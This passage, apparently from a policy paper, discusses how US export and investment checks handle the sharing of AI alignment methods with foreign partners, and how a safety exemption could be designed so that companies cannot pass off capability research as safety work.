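American procedures have a similar gap. Bucknall and colleagues explain that researchers who work with foreign partners may have to check sanctions lists, possible military links and the Commerce Department's list of controlled items. Companies face reviews of foreign investment. Few of these checks consider the details of a particular technology, so someone who wants to share an alignment method has no clear framework for judging how much capability they would share with it.

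A government could exempt safety methods, but companies would then have a reason to describe capability research as safety research. Ren and colleagues found that many safety benchmarks mostly measure general ability, so a good safety score would not be enough to qualify a method for the exemption. Officials could instead ask for a comparison of the same model with and without the method, or exempt only a list of named items, such as incident reports and monitoring software with public code. They would have to revise the list regularly. China's commerce ministry already plans to revise its own list by removing technologies once they are no longer advanced.
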